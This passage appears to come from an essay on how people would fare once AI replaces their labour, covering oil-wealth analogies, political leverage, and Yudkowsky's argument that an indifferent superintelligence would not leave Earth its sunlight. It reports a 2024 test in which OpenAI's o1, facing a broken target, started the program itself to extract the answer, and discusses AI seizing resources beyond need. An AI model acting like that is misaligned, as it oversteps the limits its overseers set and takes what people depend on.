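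Oil wealth does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they fear a revolt.

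Norway shared its oil wealth without such a threat because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that a country's institutions before AI replaces its workers matter a great deal, and that neglect is less certain than the word "curse" implies. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who pay little tax but vote in large numbers.

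But pensioners also have working children, and most workers expect to retire. If nobody's work were needed, voters could no longer back their demands by striking. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would replace strikes, because governments with advanced AI could detect most plots and use drones against an uprising.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They point out that taxing the rich would no longer discourage hard work, since the rich would not be working either, and that people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also argue that political power can come from being able to cause damage as well as from being needed. Technology such as engineered viruses may spread that ability widely. They would want people to have only enough of that ability to demand a say in government, and compare arranging this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps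 people fit.

This is the weakest part of their argument. A group that could seriously damage a country protected by robots might also be able to kill millions of people, and it might not use that power to help the poor. It would be safer to spread control over the machines themselves, for example by requiring several independently elected bodies to approve any use of a robotic army. People would have to win such rules while their labour and votes still gave them influence, and the rules would help only if AI systems obeyed them.

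### Whether a little goodwill would be enough

The owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, might choose to support people even if nothing forced them to. Doing so could take only a small share of their resources. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run every human body, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Feeding people takes far more sunlight because crops capture it inefficiently, but even all the sunlight that reaches Earth is a tiny part of the Sun's output.

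Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the sacrifice doesn't protect people if the AI has no interest in making it. Bernard Arnault could spare the $77, but only "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on that condition. An AI indifferent to people would lose slightly by leaving them their sunlight and gain nothing.

He also doubts that AI systems would be content with less than they could take. If OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers train AI to keep trying when a problem is hard. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the program it was supposed to break into hadn't started. It found a way to start the program and made it output the answer.

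One reader objected that the post ignores a better argument, which is that superintelligent AI might care slightly about what happens to people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested this, and Carl Shulman largely agrees. Another reader estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, around 0.06% of his fortune. An AI that spent the same fraction of its resources on people would give them more than a million times what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. Someone else added that people would only be asking to keep what they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift.

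These replies show that slight concern for people could be enough, but not that AI systems would have it. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could spare the resources to keep people alive if it cared about them, but he thinks developers don't know how to make it care. Arnault's generosity is poor evidence about AI because he is human and chooses the causes he gives to.

An AI that cared slightly about people might also act on that concern in ways they would not want. One reader pointed out that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would let that person die if it cost two. An AI might prefer to keep people as pets, or to create new beings that better fit its idea of a happy human. Another reader worried about outcomes worse than death.

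The cost of goodwill also depends on what else AI could do with the resources people use. If AI spread across the solar system, Earth would be a tiny part of what it controlled. If it stayed on Earth, land would become more valuable as the economy grew. Suppose land always earns 10% of the island's income and feeding the islanders takes a fifth of the land. Leaving them that land would cost the owners 2% of total income, however rich they became.

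Human owners are more likely to share their wealth than an indifferent AI, because most people care at least a little about others. But this concern has not been enough to end poverty. Raising everyone above the extreme poverty line would take well under 1% of the world's income, yet hundreds of millions of people remain below it. War and bad government cause some of this poverty, and money alone cannot fix them, but rich countries have also chosen to give less than is needed.

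Some owners might be able to support everyone without the others' help. If ten people shared the island's $120 million equally, one of them could pay for everybody's basic needs with about 8% of their income. But over time, owners who gave away less would grow richer than those who gave away more, so generous people might control a shrinking part of the economy. They could slow this by giving through foundations that spend little of their capital each year. A foundation that earned 20% a year and gave away 1% would still grow by 19%, almost as fast as the wealth of an owner who gave nothing.
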